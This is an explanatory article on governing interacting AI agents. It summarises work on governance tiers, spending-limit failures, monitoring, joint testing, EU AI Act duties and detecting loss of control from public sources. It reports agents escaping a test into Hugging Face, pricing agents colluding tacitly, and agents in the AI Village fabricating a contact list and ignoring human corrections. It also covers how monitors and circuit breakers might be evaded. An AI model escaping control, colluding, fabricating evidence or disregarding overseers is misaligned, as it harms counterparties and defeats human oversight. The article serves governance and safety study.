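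Reid and colleagues describe what can go wrong when agents interact and list possible controls for each failure. They make no policy recommendations and leave each company to decide which controls are worth the cost. They consulted people from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups that sell agents.

### Who can act in each tier

The framework has three tiers. A system's tier depends on the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact in it.

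| Tier | Rules | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization sets them for every agent | That organization, over the whole system | The pump manufacturer's two purchasing agents, each ordering €9,000 of bearings |
| Federated governance | Several organizations accept a common set | Each organization over its own agents; the participants jointly, or a platform operator, over what passes between them | The purchasing agent and the sales agent trading in a marketplace with binding terms |
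| Open environments | None, apart from voluntary standards | Each organization over its own agents, and nobody over the rest | The purchasing agent dealing with an unknown seller it found online |

A company's tier depends on where it deploys an agent, regardless of how capable the agent is. A company can also enter a higher tier without noticing, for example when customers start sending their own agents to talk to a customer-service agent that was built to talk to people.

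Agents can also leave their tier. OpenAI meant its July test to be a closed system that it governed alone, but its agents reached Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. An organization with authority over every agent may also fail to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June but let it run.

A federated arrangement consists of an agreement between the participants and infrastructure that their agents share. The agreement sets out what participants must give one another, such as test results and incident reports, and how they will settle disputes. The infrastructure includes message formats, identity checks and logs. An "organization" can also be a department or team, so a company may need such an arrangement internally if its divisions have different interests.

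In an open environment, a company can restrict its agent's tools and goals so tightly that a hostile counterparty could do little damage, or it can give the agent more freedom but let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, which needs registries and identity services that barely exist yet.

### A spending limit that changed during a negotiation

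In one of the report's examples, a company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, with permission to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the manager in charge realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

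Several of the controls that Reid and colleagues list could apply here, at different times:

| When | Control | Who provides it | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trading | A joint test in which the limit changes during a negotiation | Marketplace and participants | Yes, if someone thought to test this case |
| Just before the deal | The agent checks its current limit again | Buyer | Yes |
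| Just before the deal | A person approves every large purchase | Buyer | Yes, if the reviewer knows the new limit |
| Just before the deal | Both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format | Marketplace | Only if the buyer compares the terms with the new limit |
| Just after the deal | A cooling-off period before the deal becomes final | Marketplace | Yes, if the manager notices in time |
| Later | The marketplace's dispute process | Marketplace | Perhaps, but slowly |

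The simplest fix is the second check of the limit, which the buyer could have installed without anyone's help. Although the deal was between two companies, the fault was inside one of them. The boundary between the companies matters because it makes the mistake hard to undo. The seller may already have shipped the servers or ordered parts.

The seller couldn't have caught the mistake, because it couldn't see the buyer's limit. The buyer has good reason to hide it, since a seller who knew the limit could hold out for the full amount. For other negotiations, Reid and colleagues suggest certificates that prove a claim, such as "sufficient funds", without revealing the account balance. A similar certificate could prove that the agreed price is within the buyer's current limit. The permission system would have to issue it at the moment of the deal, because the agent would have certified the price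 against the old limit.

Monitoring the whole marketplace would not have helped, because this was one ordinary-looking purchase. An incident report could still warn other buyers that use the same agent software that it checks the limit only once.

### The population-scale monitoring gap

A company may have complete records of its own agents and still not know that they are part of a harmful pattern. Reid and colleagues call this the *population-scale monitoring gap*. Their example is a marketplace where several large sellers use pricing agents, each instructed to maximize its owner's profit margin. Each agent observes that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Without exchanging messages, the agents settle on prices well above the competitive level.

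Something similar may have happened with older software. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, and the evidence that agents built on language models will have the same effect comes from simulations.

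Reid and colleagues propose two remedies for the gap, an agreement among participants and shared infrastructure. The agreement would require participants to report incidents to one another, because a failure that spreads between companies may be visible in only one of them. The infrastructure would include a monitor that combines data from all participants and looks for patterns such as synchronized price changes. A suspicious pattern could trigger a *circuit breaker*, an automatic limit or pause like those that stock exchanges use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the shared rules can require every participant to supply monitoring data.

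The two remedies suit different failures. In the pricing example, no seller has an incident to report, because each seller's agent is following instructions and making money. Only a monitor with every seller's prices can detect the pattern, and the marketplace operator already has those prices.

In the July intrusion, incident reports would have been more useful. If companies had been required to report suspicious use of a supplier's product, JFrog could have received a warning as early as June 27, nine days before OpenAI told it about a flaw in Artifactory. Hugging Face would have benefited only if the requirement also covered companies that had not joined a common environment with OpenAI.

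Population monitoring can also raise false alarms, like every detector in the earlier cases. Sellers may raise prices together because their wholesale costs have gone up. In the report's example, the marketplace automatically suspends the agents whose prices moved together, which could shut out honest sellers. Reid and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen. For circuit breakers that protect a common resource, they recommend hiding the trigger conditions so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. If a marketplace also hid the conditions for price suspensions, a suspended seller would struggle to show that the suspension was a mistake.

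The monitor also needs to know which agents have the same owner. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 human owners. Without reliable identities, a monitor could mistake one owner's agents for many independent buyers or competing sellers.

### The joint evaluation gap

No single company can test the whole system before using it, either. Reid and colleagues call this the *joint evaluation gap*. The pump manufacturer can test its own purchasing agent, but it can't copy the supplier's sales agent into its laboratory or inspect how that agent works. Failures such as collusion and deceptive bargaining appear only when agents have different owners with competing interests.

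The proposal is to make joint tests a condition of taking part. The shared infrastructure would include a *sandbox*, a closed copy of the trading environment where the real agents can deal with one another without real consequences. Testers could delay messages, feed an agent contradictory data or plant a compromised agent, then check whether the other agents contain the problem or make it worse.

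If no sandbox exists, a company can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, for example from copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable because it depends on the company's guesses. Copies are also likely to share the original's weaknesses, and even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

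Joint tests would take a lot of work. Testers have to repeat each run many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents. A passing result also becomes outdated when any participant changes its model or instructions, or when the other agents in the market change their behaviour.

Reid and colleagues want the results shared among participants, but this could discourage companies from joining. A customer that could run a thousand practice negotiations against a supplier's sales agent might learn the lowest price the agent will accept. A neutral operator could run the tests and publish only the safety failures, but participants would then have to trust the operator's judgment about what counts as a safety failure.

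Even well-tested systems fail, so participants also need a joint response plan. Reid and colleagues propose agreeing on one in advance for data leaks, and the same idea would suit other incidents. A useful plan would list whom to call at each company, which records to preserve, which identifiers to compare and who may suspend an agent. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to work most of this out during the incident.

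### What exists, and who would pay

The controls that a single company can install for itself are mostly available now, while those that need several companies are mostly proposals.

| Control | State in 2026 | Who would run it or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated permission checks, spending limits, human approval | Available | The company that owns the agent |
| Agent identities that work across companies | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer | Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government funding |
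| Shared incident reporting | Public databases collect mainly harms that are already public | Participants, under their agreement |
| Monitoring of all agents | Possible on one platform; no infrastructure for open environments | The platform operator; nobody in open environments |
| Joint test environments | In development | No permanent operator |
| Emergency stops across platforms | None; stock exchanges provide a model | Nobody has brought the operators together |

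Reid and colleagues give no cost figures. A marketplace is the easiest case to finance, because its operator can charge fees and refuse entry to sellers that withhold data. But an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, which would give it less reason to look for collusion. Companies that trade directly would have to share the cost of a monitor and agree on who runs it. In the cases from finance and network security, a public authority or a neutral network provider ran the monitoring, but no equivalent exists yet for agents.

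For open environments, Reid and colleagues compare the missing identity issuer to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They found no organization with both the standing and the funding to issue identities to agents. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped agents on several platforms because of a false alarm.

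Much of the federated tier also describes systems that companies haven't built yet. In the consultations, companies rarely connected agents on purpose, and customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The closest working precedent in the report for shared monitoring is a 2025 trial run by Swift, the payment-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

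One of the report's own cases shows that full visibility and a recommended control may not be enough. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while several agents were organizing an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days. The group already mixed models from different companies, which Reid and colleagues recommend to prevent shared errors. People watching the agents repeatedly told them that there was no list, but the agents ignored them until a person stepped in to end the search.

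The framework is therefore more convincing as a guide to who can act than as evidence that the controls work. Its most practical advice is that a company should find out which failures it can't fix alone before sending an agent into a market.

### Responsibility for joining the records

Reid and colleagues assign cross-company records to the shared framework. Each participant would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a common identity system would link those records into one history.

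Experts from AI companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 divided the work differently. In their guidance, the developers of an agent build its logging, and the companies that deploy it protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer has to keep the audit trail coherent, including when it crosses organizations.

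This works well when one company's orchestrator hands out all the tasks, because that company can attach an identifier to each one. It works less well for the bearing purchase, where the purchasing agent and the sales agent deal as equals. If the buyer's orchestrator counted as the responsible one, the buyer would have to assemble evidence from a supplier it might later have a dispute with, and the guidance gives the buyer no power to demand the supplier's logs.

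The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, but they mostly follow the boundaries between companies. A *provider* under the Act is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is a company that uses the system professionally.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Providers, through the system's design |
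| 19 and 26 | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | Providers and deployers |
| 26 | Tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident | Deployers |
| 73 | Report a serious incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days at most | Providers |
| 55 | Track and report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of those models |

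None of these duties requires two companies to join their logs, though two other articles come closer. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyze their interaction with other AI systems. Article 25 requires a provider and the suppliers of its system's tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to insist on a common trace ID, but the Act doesn't prescribe one. The Act also doesn't give the buyer in an ordinary trade a right to the seller's records.

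Most of these duties wouldn't apply to the bearing purchase. An agent that buys machine parts would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, which include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Releasing a payment a few hours early also isn't a serious incident, a term that covers harm on the scale of a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property.

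The timetable has also been uncertain. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

The incident duties could still bring separate evidence together indirectly. If two companies reported the same event, an authority might notice the connection, much as a financial intelligence unit can compare reports from several banks. This would work only if both companies recognized that a serious incident had occurred and their reports contained matching details.

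### Detecting loss of control from public sources

All these arrangements need operators who cooperate or whom a regulator can compel. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers what outsiders could detect without the operators' help. It proposes using *open-source intelligence*, the analysis of publicly available information, to look for AI systems that have escaped human control. The paper draws on 14 interviews with specialists in intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety.

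Bollinger and colleagues consider two kinds of threat. In one, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires computing power or money for itself. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended while they check its work less and less. They regard the second as more urgent because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have.

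They identify 12 observable traces and give priority to three methods:

| Method | What analysts look for | How feasible Bollinger and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting conversations that users post | Deception, manipulation or refusal to follow instructions | High |
| Comparing an agent's explanations with its actions | Plausible accounts that hide what it is doing | Medium |
| Searching internet infrastructure records | Unexpected connections, or copies of an agent on new servers | Low, or high with access that a regulator could require |

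User reports are the most practical source. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already used public transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. These transcripts are useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour but can't show how common they are, because people mostly post what surprises them. People can also edit a transcript before posting it.

The infrastructure method would use sources such as the public certificate logs described in the previous section. If an agent set up its own website, the site's certificate might appear in those logs. But the certificate wouldn't show that an agent had requested it, so analysts would need further evidence to tell the site from millions of ordinary ones.

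Bollinger and colleagues state that all three methods can work without the cooperation of leading AI developers, but their own ratings fully support this only for user reports. To compare an agent's explanations with its actions, an analyst needs a record of the actions, which is often private. They also call traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models the most reliable place to detect a problem, but those companies hold the data. An agent running entirely on its owner's machines would leave much less for outsiders to find.

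According to the paper, monitors can't use public sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested the framework on a confirmed case. The framework is meant to help them notice anomalies and build an argument for access to private records. The paper proposes that an international monitoring body run it, independent of AI developers and funded at first by philanthropy. It describes lasting funding from outside the industry as the most valuable single step.

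The paper appeared on June 23, 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That intrusion would have been difficult for public monitoring. No user was talking to the agents, so there were no conversations to post, and the network name that helped identify OpenAI came from Hugging Face's investigation.
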